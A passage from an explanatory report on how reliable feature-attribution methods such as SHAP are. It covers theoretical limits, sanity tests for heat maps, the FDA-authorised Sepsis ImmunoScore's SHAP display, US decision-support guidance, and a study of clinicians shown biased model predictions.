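With conditional filling-in, *x*₂ adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. *x*₁ adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.1. With independent filling-in, *x*₂ adds nothing in either order, and *x*₁ gets the full 2.

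A feature that the model ignores can receive 45% of the credit. In this example, its share is half the correlation between the two features, so it approaches 50% as they become interchangeable. For a linear model, the independent score is the feature's weight times its distance from its average, so a feature with a weight of zero always scores zero.

### Loan refusals and gene searches

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know which features the bank's model used in her case. If the explanation names a feature that the model doesn't use, she could spend a year improving it and be refused again.

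To test this, they trained a model on Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's features by score. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one after another in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when they used the independent scores. This result was close to certain in advance because their model was a logistic regression, in which a feature's independent score is exactly the change in the model's output (in log odds) when that feature is set to its average. The test therefore judged the scores by one method's own definition, though the argument about the applicant is convincing without it.

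A biologist looking for genes that determine whether a leukaemia drug works cares little about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, and then trained a Lasso model. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than independent scores did because conditional scores gave credit to correlated genes that Lasso had dropped.

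However, the biologist can get much the same benefit by changing the model. Elastic Net, a relative of Lasso, spreads its weights over correlated genes. With independent scores, it recovered about as many of the true genes as Lasso did with conditional scores. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

Each way of filling in also has drawbacks. Independent filling-in gives the model records of people who could not exist, such as someone with a BMI of 40 and a very small waist. Sarpong and Commey describe how a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the artificial records that SHAP and LIME create, so the explanations look harmless. Conditional filling-in requires an estimate of how every group of features depends on every other, which is rarely feasible without strong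 assumptions. Its scores also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. In the mortality example, adding BMI to the list lowered the scores of the other four features, though the model hadn't changed.

For tables of measurements, Sarpong and Commey recommend independent filling-in by default, and also discussing the conditional version when features are related by construction, as when one column is calculated from another. This default seems right for a doctor who asks why the software gave her patient a 30% risk, because an exact independent score never credits a feature that the model ignores. "The Shapley value of BMI" is undefined unless the paper reporting it states how absent features were filled in.

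### What the scores cannot reveal about small changes

Independent scores have a different weakness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for a large class of methods and models, a user can't tell from the scores alone what a model would predict if one of a patient's features were slightly higher or lower.

The theorem assumes that a method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It also assumes that if a model is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part (linearity). SHAP with independent filling-in and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling-in but haven't proved it.

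The theorem also assumes flexible models. Close to the patient's value, the model must be able to behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart. Further away, it must be able to follow straight lines with a bend between them. Neural networks of ordinary size can do this, but linear models can't. Finally, some reference cases must lie outside the small range around the patient's value, which is nearly always true.

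The proof changes the model's predictions only at inputs that don't affect the explanation. Suppose a model uses only systolic blood pressure and predicts a 20% risk for a patient whose pressure is 95. The reference cases have pressures between 110 and 140 and an average predicted risk of 10%, so blood pressure gets a score of +10 points. Models A and B both fit this description, so they give the same score. But as pressure rises from 95, the predicted risk falls steadily in model A, while in model B it rises until 105 and then drops. A slightly higher pressure would therefore lower the patient's predicted risk in model A and raise it in model B.

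Conversely, the score can change even when the model stays the same near the patient. Changing model A only above 110, so that the reference cases averaged 30%, would make the score −10 points. With more features, the proof adds a separate part for each, and linearity ensures that the same method works for every score.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose a user reads the scores with a rule such as "a positive score means that raising the feature raises the prediction". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its chance of being right for the rising model it handles worst and for the falling model it handles worst. A coin flip is right 50% of the time for both. A rule that always answers "rising" is right 100% of the time for the first and never for the second. By the theorem, the two chances add up to at most 100% for any rule based only on the scores, a total that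 guessing already achieves.

The theorem is about worst cases, so it doesn't imply that explanations of real models mislead half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also give one average-case result, for curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. For certain reference data with an average of zero, the score and the curve's slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases.

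The theorem applies to three tasks. The first is telling whether the prediction responds at all to small changes in a feature. The second is *recourse*, which means telling an applicant whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The third is finding *spurious features*, such as a watermark on an X-ray, which should have no influence on a diagnosis. In each case, a score of zero doesn't show that the model is insensitive to the feature, and a positive score doesn't show that raising the feature raises the prediction.

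### Tests on trained networks

The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten networks on each data set and explained 20 cases per network. To find the true answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the predictions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did clearly better than guessing on the images.

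The tests of direction are weaker evidence against feature explanations than they look, because they relied on the rule that a higher score means raising the feature raises the prediction. That rule fails even for a linear model. If a credit model lowers the predicted risk for every extra dollar of income, income gets a positive score for an applicant who earns less than average, even though earning more would lower her predicted risk. A careful reader would notice that her income is below average and get the direction right. But Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published work, so some researchers do read scores this way. The theorem doesn't depend on the rule.

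They recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it directly on the model. To find out whether a slightly higher blood pressure would change a patient's predicted risk, the analyst enters several higher values and looks at the predictions. The number of queries she needs depends on how abruptly the model's output can change and how many features she varies together. One of their examples tests whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A dozen queries would be enough for a single feature.

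This is good advice for anyone who can run the model, such as a developer or an auditor. A doctor who sees only a list on a screen can't follow it unless the software lets her change the inputs. Direct queries also have the same weakness as independent filling-in, because changing one value while keeping the rest fixed may produce a patient who couldn't exist.

### What survives, and what a developer would have to add

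Despite the theorem, a SHAP score of +10 points for blood pressure is still a correct comparison between the patient and the reference cases. An exact, nonzero score computed with independent filling-in also proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. So a developer who finds a large score for a watermark has found a real problem, though a score of zero would not rule one out.

Calculating SHAP scores exactly doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a regression model with only two features whose exact scores are misleading. Retraining isn't the cause either, because this result applies to the scores of a single fixed model, unlike the ranking theorem of Caraker and colleagues, which needs several models that disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite the result as proof that explanation methods must disagree, but it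 doesn't show that, since two methods could agree perfectly and both fail to show which way a prediction would move.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* by asking what an explanation tells an outsider about a model beyond the prediction itself. They compare all the models that would give this patient the same prediction with the smaller group that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* only if the smaller group is less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of how complicated a group of models is.

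By this definition, SHAP is informative for decision trees with a fixed maximum depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the model's average output and on its predictions for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep enough tree can put each of the other cases in its own tiny region, so the scores put no real limit on what the tree predicts for them.

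Real software always limits the depth of its trees, but this doesn't guarantee that the favourable result covers every model in use. The result shows only that the explanation carries some information, and the proof for trees of depth *K* relies on at least 2^*K* data points. A boosted model with 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree that could be as deep as 600, for which the proof would need at least 2^600 data points, or more than 10^180.

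The definition is also demanding. Günther and colleagues show that, under it, SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature models if each part is a deep tree. Yet for such sums, SHAP gives the exact amount each feature added to a patient's prediction compared with the average, so someone who only wants to understand that prediction does learn something. Günther and colleagues reply to this objection that explanation methods also use the model's behaviour on other cases, so nobody can judge a method from one explanation. That is a fair point about choosing methods, but the single explanation still has some value.

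Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose more. A developer could state a specific way in which the model is simple, or guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the patient's data. A guarantee that predicted risk never falls as lactate rises would be even more useful to the doctor, because it establishes the direction of lactate's effect without any scores. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine these explanations being appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses.

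### Heat maps that survived scrambled weights

Some heat maps were faulty because they stayed the same when they should have changed. A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the heat maps again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that describes the network should change a great deal. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and checked whether the maps differed from those of properly trained networks.

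In Sarpong and Commey's summary of the results, guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed the test with random weights. Both methods trace the output back to the pixels using altered rules, and their maps may mostly reproduce outlines in the image, which are there whatever the network has learned. A radiologist could see a crisp outline of a tumour in a map that would look much the same if the network had learned nothing about tumours. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed both tests, and the results for Grad-CAM depend on the variant.

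The test is now a minimum requirement, but passing it proves little. A program that drew random dots would pass, because its maps change every time. Failing it can also be ambiguous. If only the last layers have random weights, the earlier layers still respond to edges and textures, so part of the map may correctly stay the same. Sarpong and Commey add that the outcome depends on the software, the network and the data.

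Their table has no results for Kernel SHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME. SHAP would almost certainly pass the test, since randomizing the model's weights changes both the prediction and the baseline. But passing would show only that the scores depend on the model, not that they answer the reader's question.

Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report at least one of these two tests, together with one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The usual faithfulness test alters the top features of one record, which can produce a record unlike any in the model's training data. An alternative called ROAR removes the top features from the whole data set, trains a new model and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after removing random features. Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar records, but the new model can rely on correlated features instead, so a small fall in accuracy doesn't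 show that the original model didn't use the removed features.

A clearer test is to plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that appears in only one class of documents. The researcher confirms that the trained model relies on the word, then checks whether the explanation ranks it among the most important features. She knows the right answer in advance, which is rarely possible with a real clinical model. However, a method that finds an obvious planted word may still miss a subtle flaw in a hospital's records.

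### The model's reasons and the patient's causes

Even a completely accurate explanation of a model doesn't explain what is happening in the patient. The vasopressors that sepsis models highlight are one example. In Chen and colleagues' mortality model, higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death, probably because serious illness can lower blood pressure and cause weight loss.

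Suppose a patient with an infection has a blood pressure of 95 and a predicted risk of 20%. If someone types 115 into the software, the prediction might fall to 12%. Among real patients with a pressure of 115, the average prediction might be 9%, because they also tend to be healthier in other ways. If a drug raises her pressure to 115, her actual risk might stay at 20%, because the drug doesn't cure the infection. Independent filling-in measures how the prediction changes when only the typed number changes, and conditional filling-in measures how it differs among real patients, so neither measures the drug's effect on her actual risk.

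Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have claimed that a feature "caused" a prediction, or that one feature matters more than another for the disease itself. Such claims need a separate model of causes and effects, whose assumptions the researcher has to defend.

A study of clinical trials shows how a Shapley value can turn into a claim about effects. Cancer trials exclude many patients, some because of abnormal blood tests. Ruishan Liu and colleagues at Stanford developed Trial Pathfinder, a program that imitates completed lung cancer trials using the records of tens of thousands of patients. It tries different sets of eligibility criteria and calculates the *hazard ratio*, which compares the death rates of patients on the two treatments and favours the new one when it is below 1. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a criterion's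 Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion, over all combinations of the others.

According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the study concluded that criteria with values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio". An average of zero doesn't imply that. Suppose a trial has two criteria:

| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.75 |
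| B only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Criteria A and B each lower the hazard ratio by 0.05 when added first and raise it by 0.05 when added second, so each has a Shapley value of zero. But dropping A from a trial that uses both would change the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.75. So even without a theorem, it is unsafe to conclude from a Shapley value of zero that dropping a criterion has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues present the study as an application of their theorem, but the theorem fits poorly because it requires features with a range of values, and a criterion is either in force or not.

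The study's main result has better support because Liu and colleagues also loosened the criteria and recalculated the hazard ratio. The number of eligible patients more than doubled, while the hazard ratio shifted by only about 0.05 on average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query.

But the recalculation still describes past records. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* points out that doctors may choose patients with a better outlook for trials, regardless of the formal criteria. Doctors can be similarly selective in ordinary care. If they gave a harsh drug to patients with poor kidney function only when those patients were otherwise strong, adding them to an imitated trial would hardly change the hazard ratio. A real trial that admitted everyone with poor kidney function could give a different result.

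The same caution applies to side effects. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that in 22 earlier cancer trials with over 11,500 patients, about the same share withdrew because of side effects whether the eligibility criteria were strict or loose. It takes this as a sign that strict criteria did little to protect patients. However, the trials with loose criteria may have tested milder drugs. To find out whether a criterion protects patients, researchers would have to admit some of the people it excludes, assign the treatment at random, and compare the results.

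## A sepsis test that shows clinicians the contribution of each measurement

In April 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a sepsis test whose results screen includes a feature explanation. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, estimates the risk that an adult has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Doctors order it once for a patient in an emergency department or hospital, when they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, this was the first AI sepsis tool the FDA had authorised, although hospitals were already using others the agency hadn't reviewed.

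### From 22 measurements to red and green bars

According to the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, the test's software takes up to 22 features from the patient's electronic record: age, six vital signs and 15 blood tests. Twelve are required, including blood pressure, creatinine and procalcitonin, a protein that rises in bacterial infections. The other ten, including lactate, are optional. If any of these is missing, the software estimates it from the available measurements.

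The model is a random forest of 1,000 trees. Prenosis trained it on 2,366 patients from three sites in Illinois and Missouri and then locked it, so it doesn't change with use. A formula rescales the forest's output to a score between 0 and 100, and fixed thresholds divide the scores into four categories. Three physicians reviewed the records of patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data and decided who had sepsis:

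| Category | Score | Patients | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 87.2 to 100 | 33 | 23 (70%) |

In about 81% of pairs made up of one patient with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis had the higher score. Watson and Updike later found, in a 2026 comparison, that the score predicted deaths in hospital better than six conventional scores and blood markers did. But the score isn't a probability, and a patient with a score of 50 has a risk below 50%. The explanation therefore divides up score points, not percentage points of risk.

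The screen shows a red bar for each feature that raised the patient's score and a green bar for each one that lowered it, with longer bars for larger SHAP scores. The sample screen in the decision summary shows a patient with a score of 92. Her breathing rate of 63 breaths a minute heads the list of features that raised it, followed by her systolic blood pressure of 77 and her procalcitonin. Platelets, creatinine, age and white cell count lowered it. Albumin is listed separately as unavailable.

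Her white cell count of 11.5 has a green bar, although it is slightly above the usual range and a doctor might expect red. This is probably because SHAP compares her with the training patients, all of whom had blood cultures because someone suspected an infection. Among them, 11.5 may be rather low. The summary includes a warning that the bars explain only how the software calculated the score, not how much weight a clinician should give a measurement.

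The software computes the bars using 100 rounds of random sampling from the training data, with a fixed seed. It uses independent (interventional) filling-in, which avoids the problem that gave BMI credit in a model that never used it, but the bars are still subject to sampling error.

### Two hundred noisy copies of each patient

Innolitics' overview of the decision summary lists reproducibility of SHAP values among the non-clinical acceptance criteria. To test reproducibility, Prenosis made 200 copies of each patient's record in the validation data, added random noise to the measurements, and computed the SHAP values for every copy.

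The noise stayed within error limits taken from CLIA, the federal rules on laboratory accuracy, or from medical research where CLIA has no limit. The summary lists these limits where it describes a separate test of the risk score, and Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page reproduces that description. The limits are 10% for procalcitonin, 25% for platelets, 4 breaths a minute for breathing rate, 15.6 points for systolic blood pressure and 1 °C for temperature. No error is allowed for age because hospitals have patients' birth dates.

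Prenosis measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). In its simplest form, this is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between patients}}{\text{variance between patients} + \text{variance from noise}}$$

An ICC of 1 means the noise made no difference to a feature's SHAP scores, and an ICC of 0.5 means the noise changed them as much as the differences between patients did. The target was an ICC above 0.90 for the ten most important features and above 0.75 for the other twelve, with none below 0.50. To meet a target, a feature's whole 95% confidence interval had to be above it.

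The top ten features all met their target, as did every other feature except temperature, which fell below 0.75. The summary attributes this to the large errors allowed for temperature, which is plausible because an error of 1 °C can make a normal temperature look like a fever. It concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct".

The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. The test's noise matches the errors that hospitals make, which many academic stability tests aren't designed to do. The score also barely changed in the separate test, where its ICC stayed at about 0.97 whichever measurement was biased, so large changes in the bars would have been hard to justify.

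But the test can't show that the values are correct. A program that ignored the model and drew each bar in proportion to how far the measurement is from the average patient's would probably get high ICCs too, because measurement errors are mostly small compared with the differences between patients.

### Why a high ICC doesn't settle the order of the bars

The ICC compares one feature's scores across patients, whereas a doctor compares different features' scores for one patient. Suppose the SHAP scores for breathing rate and blood pressure each have a standard deviation of 4.5 points between patients and 1.5 points between noisy copies of the same patient. Each feature's ICC is then 20.25/(20.25 + 2.25), or 0.90. Now take a patient whose breathing rate contributes 4 points and whose blood pressure contributes 3. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the 1-point gap has a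 standard deviation of about 2.1 points between copies, and blood pressure has the higher score in about 32% of them.

The actual ICCs were above 0.90, so the swaps may be rarer than this. Still, gaps of a point or less are probably common. The summary ranks the features by adding up the absolute SHAP scores of all the patients:

| Rank | Feature | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Procalcitonin | 26.8 |
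| 2 | Breathing rate | 26.1 |
| 3 | Platelets | 24.6 |
| 4 | Systolic blood pressure | 22.1 |
| 7 | Diastolic blood pressure | 15.9 |
| 16 | Lactate | 5.0 |
| 22 | White cell count | 2.6 |

The totals seem to be on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, with about 700 patients, procalcitonin moves the score up or down by just under 4 points on average. That is about 0.1 points more than breathing rate, so the order of those two means little.

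The order also depends on how the list divides up related measurements. The contributions of the two blood pressures add up to 38.0. If they usually push the score in the same direction, as seems likely, blood pressure as a whole contributes more than procalcitonin. Neutrophils and lymphocytes are types of white cell, so their counts and the total white cell count share credit for much the same information, and each ends up near the bottom. Lactate's low rank may be partly due to missing results, because the estimates that replace them are usually unremarkable and get short bars.

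### Kinds of stability that Prenosis didn't test

Prenosis's test changed only the measurements. The summary doesn't report SHAP scores computed with a different seed, so we can't tell from it how accurate an average of 100 rounds is. If the contribution in a single round has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 100 rounds has a typical error of 0.5 points. A feature whose true contribution is half a point larger than another's would then rank below it with about 24% of seeds. Ranking the two reliably would take about 540 rounds, according to the formula from the loan data.

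The fixed seed hides this problem because a doctor who orders the explanation twice for the same record gets the same bars. This consistency is useful for record-keeping and avoids confusing people who reopen the page, but the sampling error is still there. If the software kept its fixed seed during the noise test, that test largely missed the error too.

The summary also doesn't report how missing results affect the explanations. Most patients in the study lacked between one and five of the optional values, and Prenosis checked how this affected the risk categories. In an extreme version of this check, it replaced all ten optional values with estimates for 305 patients who had full records. Of these, 222 stayed in the same category, 76 moved to a lower one and 7 to a higher one. The explanations must have changed for many patients, because a SHAP score for an estimated albumin level reflects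 the measurements used to estimate it.

There was no retraining test either. A doctor interpreting a single patient's result doesn't need one, because the model is locked. But a researcher would need one before citing the ranking as evidence that procalcitonin is the best sign of sepsis. The forest considers only 8 of the 22 features at each split, so it has to spread its use across related measurements. Its ranking would probably change less under retraining than those of the boosted tumour models did, but only a test could confirm this.

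The background data came from three sites where 83% of the patients were white. A hospital with a different population might get a different ranking of the measurements if SHAP compared each patient with that hospital's own patients, so the doctor needs to know which patients the software uses for comparison.

### What the FDA requires for this type of device

The order of April 2024 created a new class of device, software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis, and set rules called *special controls* for every product in it. None of them mentions SHAP or feature explanations, but several affect how a company presents them:

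- The company must test the "reproducibility of the outputs based on perturbations to the inputs".
- It must show that the intended users can use the device safely and interpret its results correctly.
- The screen must come with the information that users need to interpret the outputs.
- The labelling must describe the inputs and outputs in detail and explain how to interpret them.

The decision summary lists SHAP values among the software's outputs, so the reproducibility rule arguably covers them. Prenosis seems to have read the rule that way. But the rule sets no threshold and doesn't require a company to check that an explanation matches the model. A competitor could also leave the explanation out and still comply.

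Prenosis must monitor the device after it goes on sale. Every year at first, or once it has data from at least 750 orders, the company plans to check whether sepsis is still more common in the higher categories. It will also look for changes in the incoming data and can switch off a hospital's access if it finds them. The plan as summarised doesn't include rechecking the explanations, though a change in how laboratories measure procalcitonin, for example, could alter the bars before it noticeably affected the categories.

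### Clinicians could read the bars

The rule on users led to a study of 30 clinicians: five physicians, five physician assistants, five nurse practitioners and 15 nurses. They had at least 30 minutes of training and, at least a day later, answered questions over a video call while looking at a picture of the results screen, with the user manual available. All scored above the 90% pass mark. Prenosis treated some tasks as critical, such as interpreting the risk category and finding out when a measurement was taken, but didn't include understanding the SHAP values among them.

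*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) may describe the same study, since its participants were also 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians. Each did eight assessments, in which they saw the ImmunoScore screen for real, anonymised patients, with and without the SHAP values. They had to interpret the values and say whether these helped them understand how the software had produced its result.

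The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%). They reported a better understanding in all 240, and all 30 clinicians preferred the screen that showed the values. Watson and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are useful for making such tools transparent, which may lead more clinicians to adopt the tools.

The paper's abstract doesn't name a funder, but the researchers weren't independent of the product. At least three of them also co-wrote Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues' *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, which describes how its authors built the ImmunoScore. Funders of that earlier work included the US Department of Defense's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

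The score of 98% is good evidence that clinicians can read the display. The confidence interval of 95–99% may be too narrow, because one person's eight answers are not independent, but even the lower end would be a good result. The 98% is not evidence that the bars were right. If a programming error had swapped the bars for procalcitonin and sodium, a nurse who said that sodium had raised the sepsis score most would have read the screen correctly. The clinicians would have had no way to notice the error, unless perhaps the list looked odd to them.

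The unanimous answers about understanding have the same weakness, because people can feel that they understand a calculation better after seeing a false account of it. A stronger study would include deliberately wrong explanations, such as bars from another patient with a similar score, and check whether clinicians still said that the bars helped. If they did, their approval would be weak evidence of the explanation's quality. The study also did not measure whether anyone made better decisions about patients, which takes a different kind of experiment.

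### Software that avoids FDA review by explaining itself

For some medical software, an explanation helps to determine whether the FDA regulates it at all. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
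2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions, but it isn't legally binding. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes small corrections to one from three weeks earlier. For the fourth condition, it recommends that developers state the software's purpose and inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and show the patient-specific information a clinician needs to judge the recommendation, including which data are missing.

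One of the guidance's examples comes close to requiring a feature explanation. In it, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases, fails the fourth condition and so remains a device. One of the three reasons is that clinicians get no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of SHAP scores is an obvious way for a developer to provide this information.

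No explanation could exempt the ImmunoScore from regulation, though. The guidance says that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the 2026 version dropped most of the language that made urgent uses automatically fail the third condition, and added a discussion of urgency to the fourth. The guidance counts software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, along with software that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours. The ImmunoScore doesn't raise alarms, but it does predict sepsis within 24 hours.

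The fourth condition matters more for slower decisions. Under the guidance, for instance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that estimates a patient's risk of dying in the year after a lung transplant, if the software meets the other conditions. A developer might rely on a SHAP list to show that doctors can review such an estimate.

### Whether an unreliable explanation could meet the fourth condition

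On paper, it probably could, because the legal criterion is what the software is intended to do. The guidance says that developers may need to test whether users can work with the information, but it doesn't call for testing whether an explanation agrees with the model or stays the same on a rerun. A study like Watson and colleagues' would provide the sort of evidence the guidance suggests, but clinicians could pass such a test even if the bars showing each measurement's contribution were wrong.

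A developer could also argue that the explanation is only a small part of the basis for a recommendation. The doctor can see the patient's measurements, the training population and the model's accuracy in each group of patients, and can reject the estimate on those grounds even if two bars are in the wrong order. This argument is fair when the two contributions are nearly equal, especially if the measurements are related, such as systolic and diastolic pressure.

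A list of features doesn't help a doctor review a recommendation if it names the wrong ones. Suppose a transplant model relies mainly on which hospital the patient came from, but the explanation gives most of the credit to lung function. The doctor checks the lung tests, finds them accurate and accepts the estimate. She hasn't reviewed the main basis for the recommendation, yet she relies on the software more than she would have without the list. The guidance warns of this tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much, which it calls *automation bias*. Such an explanation defeats the purpose of the fourth condition, so it shouldn't count towards meeting that condition.

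Even an accurate SHAP list gives a doctor only limited help in reviewing the test's result, because she can't redo the calculation from it the way she could with a practice guideline that adds a point for each symptom.

The FDA also checks explanations in the wrong place. Prenosis had to go through FDA review, which included a test of its SHAP values. But a developer whose software meets all four conditions can sell it without FDA review, so nobody at the agency checks the explanation that helped it qualify. The FDA could improve this by recommending that developers who rely on a feature explanation to meet the fourth condition publish tests of its accuracy and stability. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so it may have an opportunity soon.

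### Tests that would justify trusting the order for one patient

Prenosis already has SHAP scores for 200 noisy copies of each patient's data in its test. Without computing new scores, it could count, for each patient, how often the first feature stayed first and how often each pair of neighbouring bars changed places. It should leave out copies whose overall score moved by more than a point or two, because their explanations ought to change.

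The next step is to measure the sampling error. Exact SHAP scores for 22 features would require 4,194,304 combinations for each of the 2,366 training patients, or nearly 10 billion predictions per explanation. TreeSHAP is exact for the forest's raw output but not for the rescaled score on the screen. Prenosis could instead run 10,000 rounds for a few hundred patients, which would have a tenth of the sampling error of 100 rounds, and compare the results with the 100-round bars. If the order often differed, Prenosis could fix this by using more rounds in the product. It could also test how missing values affect the order by deleting optional results from complete records, following the patterns of missing results in real hospitals.

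These tests could show, for example, that breathing rate ranked above blood pressure in 95% of the noisy copies and still did with 10,000 rounds. A doctor could then trust that order for that patient and this locked model without a retraining test, though Prenosis should repeat the other tests whenever it updates the model. If the tests can't establish which of two measurements contributed more, the screen shouldn't suggest that one bar is longer.

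None of this would tell the doctor what to treat first. The patient on the sample screen was taking 63 breaths a minute and had a systolic pressure of 77, and both needed urgent attention regardless of which bar was longer. If the doctor wants to know how much a doubtful reading matters, it would be more useful to let her enter the repeat measurement and see the new score.

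## Clinicians shown explanations of a biased model

The clinicians who tried the ImmunoScore screen could read its bars, but the study didn't test whether the bars would help them notice a faulty model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models and tested whether heat maps stopped the clinicians from following those predictions.

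Following a bad prediction is one form of *overreliance*, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect output from an AI system or leaving a decision to it when that is inappropriate. A good explanation should reduce overreliance, because a doctor who can see that a model's reasons are bad can ignore its answer. The FDA relies on the same idea when it exempts software whose recommendations a clinician can review.

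### Nine patients with respiratory failure

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part. They worked through *vignettes*, short case descriptions used in place of seeing patients in person. The vignettes described nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, the clinicians read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) had caused the failure. A patient could have more than one of these causes.

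The clinicians had no help from AI for two of the patients, which gave the researchers a baseline. For six others, they also saw a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with heat maps laid over the X-rays (226 people). In both groups, the predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a biased model for the other three.

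The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia model. Models can also learn shortcuts like this by accident. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that being female lowers the risk.

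Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. As The Hospitalist explains, accuracy here means the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments. With AI, it changed as follows:

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
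| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine assessments in the biased cases, three diagnoses for each of three patients, so a fall of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. The heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, which is a slightly stronger claim than their data support. The heat maps may have slightly increased the harm, had no effect, or undone more than half of it. A full recovery is very unlikely, because accuracy with the heat maps was still clearly below the baseline.

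It's also doubtful that the heat maps helped much with the standard model. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the predictions alone and by 4.4 points with heat maps added, so the heat maps account for 1.5 points. About two thirds of each increase's confidence interval overlaps with the other's.

The AI's net effect depends on how many patients the bias affects. Based on the estimates in the table, predictions without heat maps would do more harm than good once about 20% of patients received biased predictions. With heat maps, the threshold is about 33%. By these rough figures, a hospital could see a small average improvement while its patients over 80 got worse diagnoses than before.

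### The heat maps showed the fault

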